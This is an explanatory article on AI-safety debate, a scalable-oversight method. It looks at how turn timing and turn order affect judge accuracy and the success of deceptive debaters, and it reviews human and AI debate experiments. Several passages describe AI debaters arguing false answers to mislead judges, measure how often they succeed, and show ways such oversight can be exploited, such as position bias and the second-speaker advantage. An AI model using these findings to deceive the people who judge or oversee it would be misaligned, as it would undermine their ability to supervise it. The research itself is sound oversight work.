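# Asynchronous turn-taking in debates and other judged contests: effects on accuracy, deception and lost context

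## What asynchronous means in a judged contest

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising an expert who knows more than the supervisor. Two advocates defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's case, and a judge who could not have settled the question alone decides between them. People or AI systems can fill all three roles. The exchange may take a few minutes of live talk or run for a week, with each side writing when it has time. Law courts, scientific journals and chess clubs used both arrangements long before computer scientists studied them.

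### Supervising someone who knows more

AI developers commonly improve a system by showing people its answers and rewarding it for the ones they approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot give feedback that would make it more correct. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

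Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two AI agents as a way round it. Both agents see the question, state an answer, and take turns making short statements. A human then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information, so one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, the agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point, rather than compare everything about the two places, because an agent with a stronger objection would have raised it.

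In a stricter example from the same paper, the judge's work shrinks at every turn. Alice claims that a certain number of primes lie below some large limit, and she must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. With a limit of one million, about twenty splits reduce the dispute to a single number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory terms, perfect play lets a judge with limited computing time decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Checking a single expert's answer reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. "AI safety via debate" offers this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms. But the procedure works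 only if the figure Alice gave in one round still binds her in the next, which matters a good deal once turns are days apart. If everyone loses track of that figure, she can move her error from one half to the other and Bob can never pin it down.

The newest evidence tentatively suggests that people can judge such contests well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 participants, using debates between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 on scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most lay people. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. That is not far above a coin toss, though about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. When weaker AI models acted as judges, their accuracy rose in some settings and fell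 in others. These results matter in practice for AI training, where *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the weaker judge's verdict as a possible reward label for a stronger model's answer.

### One debate, played twice

Suppose Ruth and Felix are debating whether a town closed its footbridge in March because of broken cables or flood damage to a pier. Both have read the inspector's report, but Ines, the judge, has not. The true reason is the cables, and a coin toss assigned Ruth to defend that answer and Felix to defend the false one.

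In the live version, all three are on the telephone for fifteen minutes. Ruth begins by saying that the inspector examined the cables on 2 March and found broken strands, and that the town closed the bridge the next day. Felix replies that the river flooded on 1 March and that the closure order gives the pier as the reason. Ines asks him to read out the sentence that gives this reason. Felix has no time to look for a better one, so he reads a line that only calls for a diver to survey the pier. Ruth adds that the diver found nothing. Ines decides that the cables were the reason for the closure.

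The second version runs by email from Monday to Friday. Ruth and Felix open with the same words as before, she on Monday and he on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Ines asks the same question. Felix has until Thursday to answer, so he goes back through the report and finds an appendix that mentions broken strands as early as the autumn. He writes that the cables therefore cannot explain a closure in March, because only the flood was new. This is a much better case than the one he made on the telephone. Ruth has spent the week on other work. On Monday she knew that the examination of 2 March was decisive because the damage had passed the legal limit that day, but she never wrote this down, and on Friday she answers with the diver's survey alone. Ines has all the emails in front of her and notices that on Thursday Felix dropped the claim he made on Tuesday about the closure order. It is hard to say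 whether that outweighs his improved story.

Synchronous and asynchronous contests differ most obviously in the *delay between turns*, the time between one speaker's turn and the reply or judgment. Participants in a *synchronous format* are present together and reply within seconds or minutes, while those in an *asynchronous format* take their turns hours, days or weeks apart. Davies and Chandler (2011), in *Online Deliberation Design*, treat this as a continuum and point to text messages, which the recipient may answer at once or the next day. They also observe that timing implies little about the medium. Voicemail, for example, is asynchronous speech, and live chat is synchronous text.

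The turns were *sequential* in both versions, by telephone and by email, because Felix knew what Ruth had said before he answered. When turns are *simultaneous*, each side writes without seeing what the other writes in that round. Ruth and Felix could do that in two minutes on notepads or over a week in sealed letters. Irving and his co-authors suggested simultaneous turns as a remedy for any advantage in going first or second, and Carro and colleagues used them because earlier evidence suggested that judges favour the second speaker.

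Machine learning papers use "synchronous" and "asynchronous" in ways that can mislead. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, use "synchronous" for models that answer simultaneously, while *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) uses "asynchronously" for the same arrangement. Neither paper uses its term to mean waiting. In *SAUCE* (2024), a software platform for discussions between language models, "asynchronous" means that a simulated clock runs and a model may skip its turn. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), agents take turns in sequence in 42.4% of designs and contribute simultaneously in 47.0%.

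On Friday Ines also had a written record, which she had not had by telephone. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), a study of how people make sure they have understood one another, treats this separately from timing. Its term for timing is "cotemporality", which means that a message arrives roughly as its sender produces it. "Reviewability" means that the receiver can go back over the message, and "revisability" means that the sender can change it in private before it goes out. A telephone call has only cotemporality. Email has the other two, and an answering machine message is reviewable but not revisable. Two other terms in the study are easy to misread. "Simultaneity" means that both parties can send and receive at once, and "sequentiality" means that no unrelated messages come between a turn and its reply.

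The last property, *context carried between turns*, is the reasoning, evidence and commitments from earlier turns that a participant still has when the next turn begins. Clark and Brennan note that even when an email has a subject line, its reader has to remember what the message answers and imagine the circumstances in which the sender wrote it. A record helps, but it preserves only what people put into it, so Ruth could reread every word of Monday's email without recovering the reason she had left out. People can also lose context without a week's gap between turns. Irving and his co-authors worried about a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time.

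### Counting errors and counting successful lies

*Judge accuracy* is the share of contests in which the judge settles on the true answer. *Calibration* is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence are correct. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time are equally accurate, but if one always claims certainty and the other always claims 70% confidence, only the second gives useful warning that a verdict may be wrong.

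A *deceiver* is a participant who tries to get the false side accepted, and who either knows it is false or argues for it because the organiser assigned it. The deceiver's success rate is the share of contests with a deceiver in which the false side is accepted. The *deceiver's advantage* is the success rate in one format minus the success rate in another. If deceivers like Felix win 30% of live debates and 38% of week-long ones, delay gives them an advantage of eight percentage points.

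In a debate with one true and one false side, where the judge must choose, the judge's error rate equals the deceiver's success rate, so Felix's eight-point gain is an eight-point loss of accuracy for Ines. The two rates can differ if the judge may declare a draw. They also need not match in the original 2018 game, where both agents choose their own answers and may both be honest.

It also fails in *consultancy*, the usual comparison for debate, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced alongside their human debates. There the judge questions a single advocate, who argues for the false answer half of the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, accordingly compute accuracy as an average over the two assignments. Write *t* for the share of honest consultants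 whom the judge believes and *f* for the share of dishonest ones. Then

accuracy = ½ × (*t* + (1 − *f*)).

The deceiver's success rate is *f* alone, and it cannot be inferred from accuracy. The same problem arises with groups, because a group can reach a wrong answer without a liar. The invented counts below describe 100 contests of each kind. In the last row, half of the groups include a planted liar.

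| Contest | Right verdicts, no deceiver | Right verdicts, deceiver present | Judge accuracy | Deceiver's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | (none held) | 70 of 100 | 70% | 30% |
| Consultancy, trusting judge | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 50% |
| Consultancy, wary judge | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 70% | 10% |
| Group discussion | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% | 40% |

Accuracy is 70% in every case, but the deceiver's success rate ranges from 10% to 50%. Suppose the trusting judge worked live, and a week's delay turned that judge into the wary one. Belief in honest consultants and belief in dishonest ones would both fall by 40 points. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would report that delay had no effect.

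Real judges can be as lopsided as the invented ones. Michael remarked that the AI judge in the experiments by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time. AI judges in those experiments reached 54% accuracy with consultancy. If both figures describe the same sessions, the formula implies that the judge believed about 94% of honest consultants and 86% of dishonest ones. Its accuracy would then be near one half because it believed nearly every consultant, rather than because it guessed at random.

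### What delay might do

There is good reason to expect delay to help both the judge and the deceiver. As judge, Ines can reread messages, compare Thursday's with Tuesday's, and look up what a closure order normally contains. The deceiver can search for a stronger story and remove its contradictions before anyone sees it. In *Rethinking Media Richness*, Dennis and Valacich (1999) call the extent to which people can re-examine a message "reprocessability", and the extent to which its sender can fine-tune it before sending "rehearsability". They rate face-to-face talk low on both and written mail high on both, so moving a debate into letters increases both. They rate voicemail high on reprocessability but low to medium on rehearsability, and a live debate that the judge can replay should be similar.

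Honest advocates can also use the extra time to rehearse, but dishonest ones may benefit more from it. Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest debater often takes longer over a speech, though this is only one small observation.

In an experiment from the founding paper, however, the honest side won more often when the liar had to commit to a claim at the start. Two programs saw the image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a judge, also a program, which saw nothing else. One argued for the true digit and the other lied. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest program won only 74.4% and 59.7%. The committed liar did worse even though it had a form of preparation,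 since Irving and colleagues tried all nine possible lies on each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. A written record that the judge actually consults holds a human liar to an early claim in a similar way. The parallel is loose because, unlike human debaters, the programs forgot nothing and the honest one never performed below its usual level.

Both expectations find some support in a small diary study. For *Deception and Design* (2004), Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie had students log their conversations and lies for seven days, and analysed 28 of the diaries. Students lied most often on the telephone, in 37% of interactions, against 27% face to face and 14% by email. The paper attributes this to most lies arising unplanned in conversation, and to people's reluctance to lie where a record remains. But the email lies were also the most planned, at 6.3 on a nine-point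 scale against 3.3 for lies told in person. The email figures are uncertain because they rest on only nine lies in 155 messages, a raw share nearer 6% than 14%. The low frequency of email lies also offers a debate judge little reassurance, because the students could choose not to lie, while a deceiver in a debate with assigned sides cannot. The extra planning, however, is what Felix did between Wednesday and Thursday.

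## Human text debates at New York University

The debates that Michael and colleagues ran at New York University in 2023 most closely resemble Ruth and Felix's week-long argument by email. Nineteen people debated and judged in writing on a web platform between February and August. They could take a turn at any time, but the team also set weekly hours when it asked debaters to work, so that exchanges would be almost live. A reply could come within minutes or the following week. Twelve of the nineteen were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

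### Hidden stories and short speeches

Each debate was about a question on a science-fiction story, which the debaters could consult throughout but the judge never saw in full. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The team picked questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. General knowledge was little help because the plots were invented. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

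In "The Cool War", for example, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own scheme. A debater defending the false answer, that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, could quote his remark, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

A speech could have up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be verified quotation. The platform highlighted verified quotations, so a debater could pick a misleading line but could not pass off an invented one as verified. The judge saw every quotation so far beside the transcript, arranged in the order of the story. On each turn the judge wrote questions or comments, gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see, and chose whether to continue or stop. In consultancies, the consultant had twice the allowance,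 so the amount of argument per round was the same as in debates.

A debate that stays open for days also gives people time to talk about it. The team kept participants anonymous to one another until the end, let each person judge only one question per story, and discussed a story as a group only after everyone had finished with it.

### Why the turns came in that order

Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. The team wanted to keep the first speaker from framing the question, and to make the liar invent a convincing account before seeing the honest one. Under this rule, Felix would have had to send his flood story on Monday without knowing that Ruth would mention the broken strands.

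After the opening statements, the judge wrote first in each round, followed by debater A and then debater B. This kept the argument on one thread, which the team thought was easier for a judge to follow. It also let B answer A's newest points before the judge saw them, but B was equally likely to be the honest or the dishonest debater. Later experiments with AI debaters compare sequential and simultaneous turns.

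In some of the early pilots, the debaters took turns without the judge until both agreed to stop. They often stopped too early because the honest debater overestimated how strong the case looked to someone who had not read the story. Debaters also could not tell whether they had answered a point, and sometimes argued the same one repeatedly. Giving the judge a turn in every round addressed both problems. A turn like this could have prompted Ruth to state the legal limit that she never wrote down.

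The platform also held back each speech until both debaters had submitted theirs. The dishonest debater often took longer, so a judge who saw the speeches arrive one by one could have used the delay to guess who was lying. Michael and colleagues give no figures for the difference, so we can't tell from their paper how accurate such guesses would have been. The clue is probably strongest when everyone is online together and a long pause stands out. In a debate spread over days, a debater may be slow for unrelated reasons, such as an exam.

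Holding speeches back is a drawback in a slow debate, because nobody can read the quicker debater's speech until the other debater has finished. It also cannot hide how long a consultant takes to respond, because a consultancy has no second speech to wait for. If some judges correctly treated a consultant's silence as a sign of lying, the results would overstate how well consultancy works and understate the advantage of debate.

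### What the judges got right

The team collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. In some of them, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
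| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate in human debates than in human consultancies, and they needed fewer rounds. Their accuracy in debates was 8.5 points below 92.5%, which the team estimated as a realistic ceiling because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Judges' stated confidence was off by eleven percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.11). They were still overconfident at the top of the scale. When they gave one answer a probability of at least 95% in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

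The evidence for the ten-point gap is fairly weak. Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04, meaning a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty-five if the two formats were equally good. The published percentages are consistent with 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. If judges had got one more debate wrong, the same test would have given about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Allowing for differences between individual judges gives p = 0.0487. The team added consultancy only in June, so the comparison partly reflects changes in who was taking part and how much practice they had. In a later talk, Michael named the study's use of a single domain, short stories, as a caveat.

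The gap in deception is much wider than the gap in accuracy. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters won only 16% of debates, which is the judges' error rate. If half of the consultants were honest, the accuracy formula implies that judges believed about 88% of the honest ones. Honest debaters won 84% of debates, so facing an opponent reduced the honest side's success only slightly but cut the dishonest side's by more than half. GPT-4 was worse at deceiving judges than the human consultants were. Judges answered correctly in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, and in only 74% of those where it argued for the right one.

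### Stopping too soon

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what went wrong. In six of the 24 debates with a wrong verdict (25%), the judge stopped after a single round, and in another two (8%) the judge stopped immediately after switching to the other answer. In all eight (33%), the debaters had no chance to respond to the reasoning that decided the verdict.

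Correcting all eight would have raised accuracy to about 90%. Longer debates would probably have raised it less, because many errors had several causes and an extra round can also mislead a judge. The team labelled only the wrong verdicts, so it is unclear how often a quick decision was a good one. In one transcript from the team's published random sample, the judge settled on 99% confidence after the opening statements and was right.

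Other common errors came from overlooked material. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. Both errors occurred even though participants could log in at any hour and take as long as they wanted.

The judges had a reason to continue. The team ranked them by their average score on the formula

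score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. Giving the truth only 10% costs much more, at −3.32 before any deduction for rounds. The logarithm makes honesty the best policy, since judges get their highest expected score by stating exactly what they believe. The charge for rounds does not disturb this, because it is the same whatever probability the judge states.

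Suppose a calibrated judge is 90% sure. Nine times in ten the favoured answer is right and the judge scores log₂(0.9), and one time in ten it is wrong and the judge scores log₂(0.1). The expected score, before the charge for rounds, is

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.469.

For a judge who is 92% sure and equally well calibrated, the same calculation gives −0.402. That is an improvement of about 0.067, which exceeds the 0.05 penalty for another round, so the round is worthwhile even if it adds only two percentage points of well-founded confidence. Most of the benefit comes from being wrong less often. If the favoured answer was right all along, moving from 90% to 92% adds only 0.032, which is less than the penalty. A round that would settle the question completely is worth the penalty for any judge who is less than about 99.4% sure.

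On average, each round of human debate improved the judge's score by 0.09 before the penalty for that round, which was more than the penalty itself. Each round of human consultancy improved it by 0.01. A judge who answered 50% at the start of every consultancy and ended the session there would have scored −1, better than the actual average of −1.24.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges still stopped early because judging another round took time and effort, which the scoring formula left out. Delay makes this omission more serious. The formula deducts 0.05 for another round whether the replies arrive in ten minutes or ten days, but after ten days the judge also has to work out where the argument stood. The team paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores, so a better score brought only a higher place in the ranking.

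Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their side, with no penalty for length. The team feared that with such a penalty, a debater who expected to lose would try to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing worse.

### Debates that ended after one or two turns

Earlier experiments at the same university had found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for each of two answers, supporting their arguments with short extracts from the story. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the whole story, and varied whether they also saw the extracts, or the extracts and the arguments. The extracts helped, but the arguments brought no clear further benefit, and workers did best with the extracts alone. The researchers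 noted that the writers had not responded to each other's arguments, and suggested that debate might need several turns.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a second turn, in which new writers attacked the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a pool of 32, had five minutes for each decision and could abstain. With only a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% after reading both rounds of argument, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% with extracts alone. When the researchers made it worthwhile to abstain below 75% confidence, the error rates were 13.3% and 13.7%. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

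| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | 2023 debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to an argument | None | One counter-argument | As many as the judge wanted |
| Judge's questions | None | None | In every round |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Judge's time to decide | About 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Unlimited |
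| Who judged | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | Participants in the debates |
| Comparison | Story, with or without extracts | Story with extracts | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues think the fixed length may have mattered because a writer who never has to defend a claim can lie more freely. In the 2023 debates, another round was always possible, so any claim might be challenged. They also point out that a judge who can skim the story needs the debaters less and may give them little attention.

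The results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a reader who already has the story and the best extracts from it. The 2023 experiment compared two opposed experts with one unreliable expert. No judge in it worked from quotations alone, so it cannot show how much of the 84% came from the arguments and how much from the quoted evidence. However, the amount of quotation cannot explain debate's advantage, because human consultants quoted more of the story (5.8%) than debaters did (3.5%).

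We can't learn anything about delay from the null result in the two-turn experiment. That experiment also had a long gap between turns, in a sense, because people hired for a later project wrote the counter-arguments and the original writers never returned to answer them. But the judges read everything in one sitting, and the studies differ in too many other ways.

### Traces of the days between turns

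Michael and colleagues did not experimentally vary the delay between turns or report how long it was, so the 84% is an average over an unknown mixture of quick and slow debates. Unequal waiting is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy. After the openings, each debate round involves three waits for someone else's turn and each consultancy round involves two, so an average-length debate has about seven waits and an average-length consultancy about eight.

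The participants' messages give some idea of how the gaps between turns affected the debates. In the human debate on "The Cool War", the judge complained that the honest debater's evidence never mentioned arms, and gave the false answer 70%. The debater pointed out that the quotation contained the words "a cache of small arms". On the next turn the judge apologised, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week", and gave the true answer 60%, then 99% a round later. The judge had apparently been away from the evidence for days, but both participants could still check the quotation on the screen.

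A permanent record can also hurt an honest debater. In a debate about a story called "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater said that some stolen emeralds were already on Jupiter. The opponent quoted a passage that placed them on Mars. The honest debater admitted to having read the story too quickly, but the judge called the mistake a lie and gave the false answer a 90% probability. More time before the first speech might have prevented the mistake, but longer gaps between later turns would not have removed it from the record.

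In two of the ten human transcripts that the team picked at random, participants mention slowness. In one, a debater says they were "re-assigned" to a debate already in progress, which suggests that they took over someone else's argument. The opponent then offers no argument, and the judge closes at 99% with a correct verdict, complaining that the debate "has taken too long". In the other, a consultant has been sending the judge reminders, and the judge apologises and explains that confusing debates get put off.

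That apology would complicate measuring the effect of delay from these sessions. If judges put off the hardest cases, slow debates will show more errors even if waiting does no harm. Dishonest debaters who need longer to write would have a similar effect, since a slow debate might then involve an especially careful liar.

Such a reanalysis also needs the time of each turn. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the data through the university's archive as a single 19.41 MB file. The catalogue entry does not list what is recorded for each turn, so it is unclear whether the file includes time stamps. If it does, researchers could at least measure how much longer dishonest debaters took and how often a judge who knew the times would have guessed the liar correctly. They could do this even though the delays were not randomly assigned, but they would need to run new debates with random delays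 to find out whether a week's wait makes a judge more or less accurate.

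## AI debaters speaking at the same time or in turn

The New York University team had its debaters write their opening statements simultaneously and then take turns, but never compared this order with any other. Researchers have since tested AI debaters speaking simultaneously and in turn, and have mostly found no difference in how often the judge gets the answer right. This is a little surprising, because two economists had shown long before that, in a debate small enough to solve completely, the judge does better when the second speaker has to answer the first.

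### A debate about five facts

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) imagined a listener who must choose between two answers. Each of five equally important facts favours one answer, and the right answer is the one that at least three of them favour. Two debaters know all the facts, and each wants their own answer to win whether or not it is right. The listener knows none of the facts and has time to hear only two. Debaters can reveal only facts that help their own side, and they cannot misstate them.

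One of the paper's examples involves two television channels. For each of the five weekdays, an expert has written a report on which channel has the better programmes. Ruth argues for channel A and Felix for channel B, and Ines has to decide which channel is better on most days. Before the debate, Ines announces a rule for who wins after any pair of quotations. If she could hear three reports, she would always choose correctly, because she could ask Ruth for three in favour of A and choose B if Ruth failed to produce them. With only two, every rule gives the wrong answer for some of the 32 possible combinations of reports. Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the fewest wrong answers possible in each format.

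| Format | What Ines hears | Fewest mistakes in 32 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | Two reports from Ruth | 4 |
| Simultaneous turns | One report from each, chosen without seeing the other's | 5 |
| Sequential turns | One report from Ruth, then one from Felix, who has heard hers | 3 |

If all combinations are equally likely, Ines is right 91% of the time with sequential turns, 88% with one speaker and 84% with simultaneous turns. She needs the following rule to reach 91% with sequential turns.

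| Day that Ruth quotes | Days with which Felix can beat it |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose channel A is better on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, so Ruth ought to win. She quotes Monday's report. Felix could beat it only with Tuesday's, but that favours A too, so he quotes Wednesday's, which favours B. If Ines considers only the quoted reports, she has one for each channel, and the chance that A is better overall is 50%. But she knows that Felix would have quoted Tuesday's report if it had favoured B, so she can count Tuesday for A. A then leads by two to one, and B can overtake it only by winning both Thursday and Friday, so the chance that A is better overall is 75%.

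If Felix had been able to quote Tuesday's report, the literal score would again have been one each, but Ines would have put the chance that A leads at only 20%. Ruth would have opened with a different day if any other opening could have won, so only five combinations are consistent with her choice of Monday and his reply, and A leads in one of them. In both cases Ines learns from the quotation and from the speaker's choice of it. The rule still picks the wrong winner for three combinations. Ruth wins when A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday, and Felix wins when A is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

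With simultaneous turns, Felix has to guess which point he is answering. One of the best rules for that format lets him win if he quotes a day next to Ruth's, counting Friday as next to Monday. Suppose A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, so Felix ought to win. He needs Friday's report if Ruth quotes Monday and Wednesday's if she quotes Tuesday. Since he can't know which she will choose, his chance of winning is one half. This happens in ten of the 32 combinations, so there are five mistakes on average.

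Letting Felix speak second would not help if Ines kept this rule. He would always find the right day, so he would win all ten of those debates, including the five he ought to lose, and Ines would still make five mistakes. To get down to three, she also has to change what she infers from his reply. A judge who took the reports literally would hear one report for each side in 30 of the 32 combinations and have to toss a coin, making 15 mistakes on average whichever order the debaters used.

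People seem to draw inferences from the evidence a debater skips. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether a favourable report about Wednesday or one about Thursday would better answer an opponent's report about Tuesday. The two reports are equally informative, but about 69% chose Wednesday's. A debater who skipped Wednesday would seem to be admitting that its report was unfavourable.

People may not be able to use the best rule, which is hard to remember and has no obvious connection with weekdays. In a more natural convention, Ruth quotes the first day in her favour, Felix quotes the next day in his, and Ines counts every skipped day against the debater who skipped it. This leads to seven mistakes, more than with a single speaker. The theoretical advantage of sequential turns is therefore small and easily lost. Glazer and Rubinstein said they were not offering a general theory of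 debate.

Their debaters also cannot lie. If Ruth could make claims without proving them, Ines could avoid mistakes altogether by asking Ruth to name three days on which A is better, and letting Felix win if he could produce a contrary report for one of them. Ruth can name three such days if they exist, and otherwise her list must include a false one. This works because Felix sees the list before he chooses his report, much as Bob chose which half of Alice's prime count to challenge.

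### Both orders before an AI judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference in judge accuracy between debates where the AIs spoke at the same time and debates where they spoke in turn. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, and the judges were the small Gemma 7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The questions, 128 from each of nine collections, covered reading comprehension, mathematics, code, logic, science and images. Cutting the debates to one round did not significantly change judge accuracy either.

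*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) also found, on a smaller scale, that neither the order of turns nor a change from two turns to four had a significant effect. The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the debaters were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator that the judge lacked.

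Their measure was not judge accuracy but the *agent score difference*, which captures how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(*p*) − log(*q*),

where *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the agent argues for it, and *q* is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the agent argues for that. If a judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. (For their own results, the researchers used a related score that avoids infinite values.) This comes closer than accuracy to showing what a deceiver gains, so the null result covers more than the judge's average performance.

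Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, also found little benefit from changing the "debate order", meaning the order in which agents discuss the characters in a logic puzzle. This result has no bearing on whether debaters should speak at the same time.

The null results are partly explained by the fact that the two orders hardly differ once a debate has several rounds. In a three-round sequential debate, the opponent can answer five of the six speeches, all but the last. In a simultaneous debate of the same length, the opponent can still answer four, because each side reads the earlier rounds before writing again. The five-fact debate has only one round, so Felix can reply if the debaters speak in turn, but nobody can if they speak at the same time. Kenton and colleagues' default of three rounds was therefore a much weaker test of the same idea.

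### The advantage of speaking last

Average accuracy can also hide an effect of speaking order. Suppose the honest debater wins 75% of simultaneous debates, and in sequential debates wins 85% when speaking second and 65% when speaking first. If each order is equally common, judge accuracy is still 75%, and a researcher who looks only at average accuracy will find no effect. But a deceiver who speaks first wins 15% of the time, and one who manages to speak second wins 35%.

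There is some evidence that AI judges favour the second speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran simultaneous and sequential debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google debated one another in every pairing, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the sequential debates, the second debater had a significant advantage. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether this made the judge less accurate. The formats also differed in more than order, because every model argued both sides of each question in the simultaneous debates, while in the sequential ones one of the two models picked the side it preferred.

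This advantage could come from the second speaker's extra chance to rebut, including a final speech that nobody can answer. It could also come from *position bias*, a tendency of AI judges to favour an answer because of where it appears in the text. Khan and colleagues found strong position biases. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, so the researchers could cancel the bias by showing the judge every debate twice, with the order of the two speeches swapped within each round. Carro and colleagues point out that this does not work for sequential debates, because the second speech refers to the first and makes no sense before it. Their result therefore does not show how much of the advantage comes from the extra rebuttal and how much from position bias.

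Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often had a position bias too, and more so in debates than in other formats. They ran debates in both orders and found no significant change in average accuracy, so they concluded that assigning positions at random is enough. That is reasonable for measuring a protocol over hundreds of questions, but less reassuring for someone who needs one verdict, because random assignment still gives one side the better position.

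### Agents who may change their minds

The largest comparison of the two orders found big effects, but its discussions had no judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran more than 30,000 debates, about half of them including open-source models, on 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. The models answered either simultaneously or in turn, with later models seeing the verdicts already given in that round. Each discussion ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

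With simultaneous turns, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict, doing so in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. With sequential turns, GPT-4.1 readily went along with the other model. When Claude spoke first, the two agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered independently.

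To separate stubbornness from compliance, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted an equation that gives every possible verdict *v* a score:

score(*v*) = *θ* + *φ* + *α*·*s* + *γ*₁·*n*₁ + *γ*₂·*n*₂.

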